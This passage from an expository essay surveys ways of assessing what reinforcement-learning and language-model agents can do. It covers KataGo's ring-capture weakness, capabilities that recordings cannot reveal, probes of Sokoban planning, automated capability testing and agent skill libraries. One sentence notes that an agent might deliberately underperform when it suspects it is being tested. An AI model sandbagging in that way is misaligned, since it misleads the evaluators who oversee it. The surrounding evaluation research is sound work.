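Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to measure whether a run is directed at any goal at all. They compare two probabilities of the recorded trajectory $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first averages over possible goals $R$, and the second averages over fixed rules $d$ that choose an action from what is immediately in front of the agent. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. The researchers tested this on four kinds of run they built in a small grid world. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

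| Run | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The measure correctly separates competent behaviour from random movement, but it gives the same high probability to the run that goes to the wrong place, because that run is also directed at a goal. To name the behaviour, an investigator would have to calculate which goal best explains the run, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

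A cluster with the wrong name can still be evidence of a capability. The CoinRun agent's runs showed that it could cross an unfamiliar level without dying, even when the coin was moved. The runs were poor evidence that it could collect a coin away from its path.

### Superhuman play and strange opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It chooses each move by searching ahead with a neural network, and the number of visits per move measures how much it searches. At 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players. Clusters made from its ordinary games would contain a vast number of examples of it skilfully defending large groups.

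Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. This training took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's own. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games when it searched ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

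The adversary gets KataGo to form a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary is not a strong player in general and loses to human amateurs. One researcher, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

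KataGo had defended large groups under a huge range of conditions, but those conditions rarely included the positions that the adversary creates. KataGo still beats strong players in ordinary games, but its defence of a large group can fail against some legal play. Its average results didn't reveal this because an opponent who is looking for a weakness doesn't choose positions at random.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits per move.

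Later repairs had similar results. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against four repaired programs. The results for each program come from the adversary that did best against it at 65,536 visits. The figure for the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, a shorter account of the research.

| Repaired program | Games the adversary won at 65,536 visits |
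|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after a year of practice on ring positions | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks added | 56% |
| A version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

In the nine-round experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained an adversary to beat the program, then trained the program to beat that adversary. The program became good at resisting the attacks it had practised against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the program's computation, won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. The same adversary won only 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, so the program's training had made attacks harder but still possible.

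KataGo's original type of network combines information from small neighbouring regions of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation with the vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly, but it lost to the same general trick. They conclude that the older type of network isn't the cause of the weakness, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would be safe.

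They also found an attack that doesn't use rings. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, although a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the repetition rule changes. The rule decides who wins there, so changing it should change the predictions. KataGo's normal success in similar-looking positions therefore doesn't show that it takes the rule into account.

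AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in *Transformers are here* that a new transformer-based KataGo network makes fewer errors in complicated fights. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show whether this one is vulnerable. The earlier transformer's losses suggest that the change of design may not have solved the problem.

Even in ordinary play, KataGo's results depend on the match conditions. *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reported that the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, won a match against KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin had a two-stone head start. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours to think, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. The result is little evidence about blind spots, but it shows that the claim "KataGo beats any human" is too broad unless it specifies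 the terms of the match.

### When a behaviour has no cluster

If a robot's behaviour clusters include no crate-pushing, the robot may be unable to push the crate, but the behaviour might be missing for several other reasons.

| Reason for the missing cluster | Can the robot push the crate? | What would help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| It pushes the crate only rarely | Possibly, or only by accident | Recording more runs |
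| Pushing the crate never served its goal | Possibly | Putting the crate in its way |
| No run began in a suitable state | Possibly | Starting it beside the crate |
| It never tried pushing during training | Probably not, though it might learn | Training it with a suitable reward |

If the behaviour might be missing only because it is rare, the observer can calculate how common it could be. A behaviour that appears in a share $p$ of runs is absent from 200 independent runs with probability $(1-p)^{200}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about 1.5 per cent. An observer who saw no crate-pushing in 200 runs can therefore be fairly confident that the robot pushes the crate in fewer than 1.5 per cent of runs under those conditions. A robot that makes 20 runs a day could still push the crate about twice a week.

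More recordings won't help if the robot has no incentive to push the crate. It was rewarded in training for opening the door, and going around the crate is usually the quickest way there. If someone puts the crate directly in front of the door, the robot has to move it to complete the task. If the robot then pushes the crate aside, it had an ability that the earlier recordings did not show.

The CoinRun agent likewise had no reason to turn back for a coin. Armstrong and colleagues trained another agent, ACE, which used images from the new levels to work out two possible goals, and a person could then choose the right one with a single answer. After 100,000 further steps of training towards that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels and went back for coins it had passed. The standard agent was trained for 200 million steps. The small amount of extra training suggests that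 the agent already had most of the skills it needed. However, ACE is a company's proprietary method, and the retrained network is a different agent.

Missing start states are a simpler problem. If the robot always starts near the key, with the crate at the far end of the room, it may never get close enough to the crate to push it. The same robot might push the crate in every run that starts beside it.

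Weak exploration is different because it affects what the agent learned. KataGo's developer says it loses partly because rings rarely form when it plays against itself, so it gets too little practice at defending them. Here the missing skill reflects a real gap in the program's ability. Likewise, a robot that never touched the crate in training may have learned nothing about pushing it. An observer who concludes that it lacks the ability will probably be right, though the robot might still learn.

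An agent might also deliberately perform below its ability when its surroundings suggest it is being tested, so poor results are not always evidence that it lacks a capability.

### Two robots with identical recordings

Better clustering cannot solve these problems in general, because two agents can produce exactly the same recordings and have different capabilities.

Suppose all 200 of the robot's runs in the two-room flat began with the door locked and the key in its usual place. The robot can unlock the door only with the key, and it never puts the key back, so no recorded state had the door unlocked and the key in its usual place. That combination will arise if the owner forgets to lock the door.

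Two policies, A and B, could both have produced the recordings:

| Situation | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked, or key moved | Acts as the recorded robot did | Acts as the recorded robot did |
| Door unlocked, key in its usual place | Pushes the crate into the doorway | Goes around the crate and leaves it alone |

For any recorded trajectory $\tau$, the two policies give the same probability to every action, and the flat responds to both in the same way, so $p_A(\tau) = p_B(\tau)$.

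If the runs are independent, the probability of the whole batch $D$ is the product of these probabilities, so it is also the same for both policies. A clustering algorithm that works from the recorded states and actions receives only $D$ and perhaps a random seed. Given the same batch and seed, it must return the same clusters whichever policy controls the robot.

In one of the 200 runs, the robot wedged the crate in the doorway. Both policies would do this equally often, so a cluster named "blocks the doorway" would be the same for both. But if the owner leaves the door unlocked, policy A reliably blocks the doorway and policy B never does, so only A has the capability. If the crate had not stuck in that one run, the cluster would be missing for both policies, and A would still have the capability. The cluster's presence or absence therefore doesn't show which policy the robot has.

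The recordings also give no reason to think one policy more likely than the other. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{p_A(D)}{p_B(D)} \cdot \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

An observer who thought B was a thousand times more likely than A before watching the robot should think the same afterwards. More runs that begin with the door locked won't change this, because both policies act the same way in them. The same construction works for any claim that depends on how an agent would act in states missing from the recordings.

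Extra assumptions can restore the inference. The simplest is that the recordings cover every state the claim is about. Then A and B can't differ in any state that matters, provided the observer has seen enough visits to each state to estimate how the policy acts there. Covering every state is realistic in a small grid world but not in Go, which has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states.

The observer could instead limit the claim to the recorded conditions. If future runs come from the same distribution as the 200 recorded ones, the robot will open a locked door in roughly three-quarters of them. This claim is useful to an owner who always locks the door, but it doesn't cover what the robot could do if someone directed it at another result.

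Another assumption is that the policy acts similarly in similar states. Suppose that moving the crate slightly changes the robot's action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that the environment otherwise responds in the same way. Over $T$ steps, the probability that the robot ever acts differently is at most $T\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, a robot that succeeded in 95 per cent of the original runs would still succeed in at least 85 per cent. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 1, so the success rate could be anything. The assumption is hard to justify in games like Go, where a single stone can decide whether a group forms a ring.

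Finally, the observer may know enough about the robot's training to think policy A very unlikely. Nobody rewarded the robot for blocking doorways, and a special routine for unlocked doors would be strange for it to learn. This is probably why most people would bet on B, and reasonably so. But intuitions about what training produces were wrong about the coin, and perhaps also about the yellow line. Evidence from other agents trained in the same way would better support the assumption.

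### Planning in Sokoban

Two agents can also behave alike for different reasons. In Sokoban, a player moves boxes onto targets in a walled grid by pushing but never pulling them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. One agent might solve a level by working out a route in advance, and another by reacting to familiar arrangements of boxes. If they made the same moves, a clustering algorithm would put their runs together, but the agent that plans would probably cope better with unfamiliar levels.

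In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside an agent to find out which it did. The agent had no built-in model of how the game works and trained for 250 million steps on levels with four boxes in an 8-by-8 grid. Its network has three layers of memory, each holding 32 numbers for every square of the board, and updates them three times before each move.

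The researchers guessed that a planning agent would store, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, or "never" if it won't. To test this, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these plans from the network's internal numbers. A probe given only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than one given the same square of the visible board. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly helped, so the network seems to store the plan for each square at the matching place in its memory.

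Together, the probes' outputs formed paths across the board, usually connecting boxes with targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra updates, the decoded plans better predicted what it later did.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plans. Each probe has a direction $w_k$ in the space of internal numbers for each answer $k$. Adding it to the numbers $g$ for a square,

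$$g' = g + w_k,$$

pushes the network towards representing that answer. The researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They marked squares on the short route as "never" and added a direction that pointed along the longer route. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives average success rates over 200 levels of each type.

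| Layer changed | Agent's own route | With random directions | Box's route | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the plans help control the agent's behaviour, especially in the third layer. The evidence for the box's route in the first layer is weaker, and the effects of the random directions varied widely. The researchers also made the 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting only 25 designs.

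Bush and colleagues also examined versions of the agent from the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately the probes could read a version's plans, the more extra levels it solved when given time to wait. We would expect this if the agent used the waiting time to plan.

In this case, internal evidence can show more than behaviour clusters do. It supports the view that the agent uses a similar process across many levels, and the agent also formed plans in unfamiliar levels with extra boxes. The interventions made the agent follow a longer route, a behaviour that would have had no cluster because the agent normally took the short one. Its weights therefore contained what it needed to follow the longer route. It is less clear whether this counts as a capability of the original agent, because the researchers had to change its internal numbers to produce the behaviour.

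Looking inside an agent can also correct the name of a behaviour cluster. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar agent, whose internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. This agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. The researchers found that pacing gave the network extra time to compute and that training encouraged it, whereas an observer might reasonably have called the cluster "aimless wandering". They used what they had learned to extend the agent to much larger puzzles than it had trained on. A follow-up paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), describes in more detail how such a network plans.

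Probes find only the concepts that researchers think to look for, and they may work less well in unusual situations. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes a way to check this in models that generate sequences of chess moves, using an adversary that plays whichever legal move makes a probe's reading of the board most inaccurate. If the model relies on the board that the probe reads, such moves should tend to lead to illegal replies. It is unclear how widely the Sokoban results apply. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

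Different parts of one network can also point to different goals. One part of the CoinRun agent chose actions, and another, the critic, estimated future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the end wall was permeable, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached it. An investigator who relied on the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but it went through all 114 times.

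Even a complete record of a network's internal activity can miss a capability. Policy A's routine for blocking the doorway could depend on a group of units that output zero unless the door is unlocked and the key is in its usual place. Those units would output zero in all 200 recorded runs. To find the routine, an investigator would have to examine the network's weights, or leave the door unlocked and see what the robot does.

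## Testing capabilities by giving the agent tasks

An owner who leaves the door unlocked will soon find out whether the robot pushes the crate into the doorway, but it is hard to think of that test among the many the owner could run. Since 2021, Siddharth Srivastava's group at Arizona State University has developed programs that choose the tests automatically. The programs give an agent tasks in a simulator and use the results to write descriptions of its capabilities. Each description states the conditions under which the agent can bring about a result and what then changes.

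### Defeating Ganon

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) explains its method with a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, has to defeat the monster Ganon, collect a key and leave through a door. An agent plays by pressing keys, but the list of keys it can press is the same however well it plays.

The method needs a vocabulary, which is a list of facts that a user would understand, such as "the monster is alive" or "this cell is empty". Each fact comes with a rule for checking whether it holds in a given state of the simulator. The program then works in five steps:

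1. It gives the agent random tasks, each with a start state and a goal state, and records every state the agent passes through.
2. It translates the states into the vocabulary. Several states in a row may have the same translation, because the vocabulary omits details such as the direction Link is facing. The program keeps only one of them.
3. It treats each remaining change as a candidate capability, whose provisional effects are the facts that became true or false.
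4. It replaces particular objects and places with placeholders, then merges candidates that have the same form.
5. It sets the agent further tasks to settle each capability's conditions and effects.

One of the capabilities it found in the game is to defeat Ganon:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| The player is at cell 1 | Cell 2 is empty |
| The monster is at cell 2 | The monster is not at cell 2 |
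| The monster is alive | The monster is not alive |
| The player is next to the monster | The player is not next to the monster |

The main step is the fifth, in which the program works out each capability's conditions and effects. A capability may require a fact to be true, require it to be false, or work either way. It may also make the fact true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. Of these nine combinations, Verma and colleagues exclude the two redundant ones, such as requiring a fact to be true and then making it true, which leaves seven. With ten facts, a single capability has $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, possible descriptions. The program avoids testing them all by settling one fact at a time, first as a condition and then as an effect. Each of these 20 decisions starts with three options, so the program only has to eliminate 40 options.

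To eliminate an option, the program compares two descriptions that differ only in the fact under test. It searches for a start state and a sequence of capabilities for which the descriptions predict different results. The agent may not be able to interpret the user's vocabulary, so the program converts the predicted states into waypoints, which are complete simulator states. It then puts the agent at one waypoint and gives it the task of reaching the next.

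For example, the program might need to find out whether Ganon must be alive or dead before Link can defeat him. It starts Link beside a living Ganon and sets the same scene without Ganon as the next waypoint. The agent reaches that waypoint, so the program rejects the description that requires Ganon to be dead.

An ordinary recording of Link defeating Ganon would have ruled out that description too. But it could not show whether Ganon has to be alive, because it fits both the description that requires this and the one that doesn't. The two differ only for states in which Ganon is not alive, so the program has to start a test in one of those.

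### What the guarantees assume

Verma and colleagues prove that the finished descriptions are consistent with the recordings, meaning that for each recorded change, some capability on the list accounts for it. The descriptions are also as detailed as the evidence permits, because any further condition or effect would conflict with something that an agent with the same recordings might do.

Another theorem concerns whether a capability description is realisable, meaning that wherever its conditions hold, some sequence of basic actions produces its effects. Verma and colleagues also prove that, given unlimited random recordings, the method will with probability 1 find every capability that the vocabulary can express.

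These results assume a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one success or failure can answer a question that might otherwise need many trials. The program must also have access to the complete state, the agent must not change during testing, and the vocabulary must be able to express the agent's capabilities correctly. The method also needs a simulator, and errors in its physics could end up in the descriptions.

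A less obvious assumption, which Verma and colleagues call local connectivity, is that if the vocabulary describes two states identically, some sequence of actions leads from either one to the other. Link can turn around, so the vocabulary can safely leave out which way Link is facing. But suppose the flat's vocabulary records only which room the crate is in, and the robot can push the crate but not pull it. A crate in the middle of the room and a crate jammed in a corner then have the same description, although the robot can't get from the second state back to the first. A description of what the robot can do could therefore be correct when the crate is free but wrong when it is jammed.

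Verma and colleagues call a description realisable if a suitable sequence of actions exists, whether or not the agent's policy would choose it. A robot could therefore have a realisable description for pushing the crate even if nothing would ever lead it to do so.

The discovery theorem also assumes that every capability has some chance of appearing in the recordings. If the robot does something only when the door is unlocked, that behaviour may have no chance of appearing in recordings that all begin with the door locked.

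### Why some agents needed more tests

Verma and colleagues tried the method in four simple games on two kinds of agent. Search agents used A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to look for a way to each waypoint. Policy agents followed rules the researchers had written by hand. None of the agents had learned its behaviour, so these experiments don't show how well the method would work on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

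The policy agents needed more tests in almost every case, although each test took less time. Many tests failed because the waypoints did not match the route the policy would take.

A robot might always go around a table on the left. If a tester asks it to reach the door by way of a spot on the right, it will fail, even though its wheels and the room allow the trip. On Harding and Sharadin's account, this failure shouldn't count against the robot's ability to reach the spot unless its behaviour was directed there. The program records a failure whether or not it was.

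If the robot has no input for choosing a goal, a tester can change only where it starts, and that failure still shows what the policy does from there. If the robot accepts goals, a failed test is better evidence that it lacks the capability. A search agent and a policy agent with the same body can therefore get different capability descriptions, and both can be correct.

### When the outcome depends on chance

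In *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023) extended the approach to environments where the same action can have different results. Their program, QACE, works out what each of the agent's commands requires and what it does. The user supplies the names of the commands, so QACE does not discover capabilities.

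One of their examples is a robot that serves in a café. Its command for picking up an item requires an empty arm, a charged battery, and the robot and the item in the same place. The command then has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The robot is holding the item | 0.7 |
| The battery runs out | 0.2 |
| Nothing changes | 0.1 |

In QACE, a test is a policy that the robot carries out several times. One policy is to pick up an item if the arm is empty, carry it to the dishwasher, and put it in. QACE first identifies the possible outcomes, then estimates the probability of each from how often it occurred.

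The experiments repeated each test five times. If a command has a one-in-ten outcome, there is about a 59 per cent chance that it won't appear in five uses of the command, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance that it won't appear in 50. QACE combines the results of all its tests, so it can still find uncommon outcomes if the command comes up often enough.

Verma and colleagues prove that QACE finds the right conditions and possible outcomes if its vocabulary contains exactly the facts needed to describe the agent. If some of these facts are missing, its findings are still correct but may be incomplete. The estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of repetitions grows, if each outcome can be identified from at least one start state. For instance, if the door is already open, "the door opens" and "nothing changes" leave the flat in the same state, so a tester has to start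 with the door closed to tell them apart.

Researchers measure the error in such descriptions by variational distance:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,c,s') \in \mathcal{D}} \left|P_{\text{true}}(s' \mid s,c) - P_{\text{learned}}(s' \mid s,c)\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of test cases, each with a start state $s$, a capability $c$ and a result $s'$. If QACE had estimated the café robot's probabilities as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each outcome appeared once in the test set, the error would be $(0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3$, or about 0.07.

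In the experiments, the error was close to zero for all five agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, an emergency responder and a lift controller. QACE learned from problems with at most seven objects, and its descriptions stayed accurate on larger ones. The researchers compared it on four of the agents with GLIB, a method that learns by having the agent pursue distant goals. QACE needed at most 4 per cent as many samples to match the accuracy at which the better version of GLIB levelled off. GLIB did slightly better on the warehouse robot, which had only two capabilities. These agents relied on planning software, so an adequate vocabulary was probably easier to find for them than for a neural network trained on camera images.

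### Discovering capabilities with uncertain results

Chance makes it harder to discover capabilities that nobody has named. If Link attacks Ganon twice, winning once and dying once, the recordings contain two different changes. A program that treated each change as a separate capability would list both "defeat Ganon" and "get killed by Ganon".

Verma, Karia and colleagues address this in *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* by having the agent repeat each change many times. Their program, SCaDA, merges two candidates only if attempts at each one sometimes produce the other's result. Having the same conditions isn't enough, because throwing a cup and putting it down gently both begin with the cup in the hand. In the researchers' sample description of an attack on Ganon, Link wins with probability 0.7 and dies with probability 0.2; otherwise nothing changes.

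SCaDA used 528 queries for the Zelda game and 849 for Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers had no correct descriptions of the game-playing agents, so they could check the results only for a simple driving agent. SCaDA found both of that agent's capabilities whenever the initial recordings were sufficient.

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, combines discovery with a more flexible kind of description. An agent that plans can often meet a missing condition by itself. For example, a robot that has to open the door from across the room may fetch the key first. The paper therefore lets a capability's outcomes depend on the start state. Its program, PCML, can also express alternative conditions, such as needing either a charged battery or a place at the charger.

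PCML first takes random actions in the simulator and records which facts change. It extends these changes to other objects of the same type, then gives the agent the task of bringing them about. The initial candidate capabilities therefore don't depend on what the agent usually does.

For each capability, PCML keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic description. Suppose a robot could start in any of ten places. It has fetched a key from three of them, failed from two, and not yet tried the other five. In the pessimistic description, the robot can fetch the key only from the three places where it succeeded. The optimistic one adds the five untested places. PCML looks for a sequence of tasks that takes the agent to states where the two descriptions differ.

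Bramblett and colleagues prove that both descriptions are correct once they agree and the program has observed every possible outcome from every state, as long as the vocabulary can express the agent's capabilities. In practice, PCML stops when time runs out or when 20 tests in a row reveal nothing new. It then returns the pessimistic description, which is safer to rely on in unfamiliar states.

One of the agents tested had learned by reinforcement learning to prepare dishes in Overcooked, a cooking game. The better of two versions of PCML had about 60 per cent less error than a method that gave the agent random sequences of tasks. This tests the approach on learned policies better than the earlier experiments with hand-written rules did, but it covers only one such agent.

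One agent controlled by a language model moved around a small grid with locked doors and lava. It fetched a blue key from the south-west in 80 per cent of attempts when it started in the north-west, but it failed when it started near the key. A tester who tried only the seemingly easy start would have concluded that the agent couldn't fetch the key. PCML's vocabulary recorded only which quarter of the grid the agent and key were in, so the description can't show which nearby squares caused the failures.

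Another agent controlled a simulated robot arm. When asked to put a green block on a yellow one, it succeeded about 6 per cent of the time and picked up the whole tower 40 per cent of the time. Someone who knew only that the agent had once stacked the blocks could not predict well what it would do when asked.

### After an update

A description of an agent's capabilities can become wrong when the agent changes. In *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022) imagine a rover that can collect a rock sample whenever its battery is at least half full. After an update, it needs a full battery. Mission planners who don't know this may send it out with too little charge.

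New abilities are easier to notice than lost ones. If the updated rover does something the old description rules out, the description must be wrong. But successful runs don't directly reveal a lost ability, because the rover may never visit the states where an action has stopped working.

The researchers' program, DAAISy, looks for indirect signs. It assumes the agent always takes the shortest route between two states. If the old description allows a four-step route but the updated rover takes five steps, perhaps because it has to recharge, some part of the shorter route no longer works. DAAISy marks the relevant facts as uncertain and tests only those.

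Nayyar and colleagues used six standard planning problems to compare DAAISy with a program that tested everything again. When half of each description had changed, DAAISy needed far fewer tests to reach the same accuracy. On the rover problem, it used 61 tests on average, while the other program used 316. However, DAAISy can miss a change that does not appear in the recordings. When everything in a description had changed, DAAISy's accuracy could be as low as 50 per cent, while the other program always produced an accurate description.

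DAAISy describes single actions in a deterministic environment, so applying it to a learned agent's capabilities would take more work. A reinforcement-learning agent may take a longer route out of habit, so a tester who treated every detour as a sign of a lost ability would run many unnecessary tests. That would still be safer than relying on the old description.

### What people learn from descriptions and clips

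Even an accurate description is of little use if people can't understand it. In 2022, Verma and colleagues reported a user study with the Zelda game. One group read descriptions of six capabilities that their method had found, and the other read descriptions of the key presses. For each of five pairs of pictures, participants then chose a sequence of capabilities or key presses that they thought would lead from the first picture to the second.

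The researchers analysed answers from 43 people in the capability group and 41 in the key-press group. The capability group answered all five questions faster, by statistically significant margins, and gave more correct answers. This is good evidence that capabilities are a convenient unit for thinking about an agent. But the groups chose from different sets of answers, and a sequence of key presses may take longer to follow. The questions also asked how the agent could reach a goal, so they didn't test whether readers would recognise a task it couldn't do.

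Video clips can also show an agent's behaviour. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) describe two earlier studies of such clips. In one, viewers watched three Pacman agents at moments when the choice of action most affected the expected score, and correctly judged which agents were better. In the other, similar moments from Pong helped viewers decide how far to trust two policies.

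Sequeira and Gervasio studied whether clips of an agent help people see what it is good and bad at. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a busy road and then a river. The first agent was skilled and reached level 4.6 on average. The second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious, and about 70 per cent of its lost lives came from running out of moves. The third had received such a large penalty for falling into the river that it never tried to cross it.

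The researchers showed people different selections of clips and asked where each agent needed more practice. They analysed answers from 77 participants. The table shows how far these answers differed from where the agents actually lost lives, excluding lives lost by running out of moves. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the greatest possible difference.

| Clips shown | Skilled agent | Overcautious agent | Agent that avoided the river |
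|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Unfavourable moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Half favourable, half unfavourable | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Half common, half rare situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

Viewers who saw the favourable moments judged the skilled agent accurately but misjudged the overcautious one, and the reverse was true for the unfavourable moments. When shown some of each, viewers misjudged the skilled agent even more. Viewers judged both agents well when they saw a mixture of common and rare situations.

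The high scores in the last column may be due more to the measure than to the viewers. The third agent never jumped into the river, so it lost no lives there. A viewer who said it needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong, even though the agent had never learned to cross. Like counting behaviour clusters, counting deaths can't reveal that an agent lacks a skill if the agent never attempts the task.

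The participants also thought they were watching people play, so viewers who knew that the players were programs might have drawn different conclusions from the same clips. Even well-chosen clips show only what the agent did. The owner of the flat can learn from a capability description that the robot needs the key to open the door, but a clip of the robot using the key doesn't show whether it could have opened the door without it.

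### What the vocabulary leaves out

Active tests can answer some questions that behaviour clusters can't. For example, a tester can move the coin in CoinRun to check whether "gets the coin" correctly describes what the agent does. Tests can also distinguish the two robots with identical recordings, one of which blocks the doorway whenever the door is unlocked and the key is in its usual place.

Suppose the vocabulary includes the positions of the crate and key and whether the door is locked. The run in which the crate got stuck makes "block the doorway" a candidate capability. To find out whether the door has to be locked, the program starts the robot with the door unlocked and the key in its usual place, then gives it the task of getting the crate into the doorway. Only policy A succeeds. PCML might miss this difference because it restarts the simulator only from states that the program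 has already visited. But its random actions might make "block the doorway" a candidate even if the crate had never got stuck in the robot's own runs.

If the vocabulary doesn't include the crate's position, the program can't discover either robot's ability to block the doorway. Pushing the crate changes none of the facts the program records, so no candidate capability appears.

Leaving out whether the door is locked causes a different mistake. Policy A would block the doorway in some tests and not in others, even though the start states all had the same description. A program that allows for chance could treat this variation as random. If half the tests began with the door unlocked, it might report that the robot blocks the doorway with probability 0.5, although the robot nearly always blocks it when the door is unlocked and hardly ever when it is locked.

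A larger vocabulary reduces these problems but requires more testing. Twenty yes-or-no facts allow more than a million combinations, although many may be impossible in a particular environment. Language models might help by suggesting what to test, as they do for other models in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (2025). But if neither the owner nor the language model includes the crate's temperature in the vocabulary, the program can't describe what happens when the robot pushes the crate against a heater.

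## Repertoires of language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as searching the web, editing a file or running code, and reading the result. In research on these agents, "skill" often means a stored procedure that the agent can load, such as a page of instructions for preparing an invoice or a script that tests a program. A skill library therefore lists what a person or program has written down. The agent may be able to do many things that its library leaves out, and it may fail at some of the things the library includes.

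### Skill libraries

In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill of this kind as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. The condition $C$ determines whether the skill suits the present situation and goal, $\pi$ is the procedure, $T$ determines when to stop, and $R$ gives the name and inputs by which an agent or another program calls the skill. Without $R$, this is close to the definition of an option. But $\pi$ may be a set of plain-language instructions, which the language model must still translate into actions.

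Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, emphasise that these skills are stored outside the model. The agent reads short descriptions first and loads the full instructions only when it needs them, and anyone can revise a skill file without retraining the model. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, loading a skill changes the background conditions but not the model's weights. If an agent reliably prepares invoices with the instructions loaded, it has that capability under those conditions. If the file contains a script that prepares the whole invoice, the agent's success is better evidence of what the script can do than of what the model can do.

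Loading a skill can also make an agent worse. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLGEN*, therefore run the same $m$ tasks with and without a skill and calculate

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{n_{01} - n_{10}}{m},$$

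where $n_{01}$ counts the failures that the skill repairs and $n_{10}$ counts the successes that it breaks. A skill that repairs 12 tasks out of 100 and breaks 5 has a net effect of 7 percentage points, but a user who needs one of those 5 tasks is better off without it. Skills that the researchers' program wrote and selected by this measure improved the average accuracy of all eight models they tried, by between 3.27 and 10.08 points.

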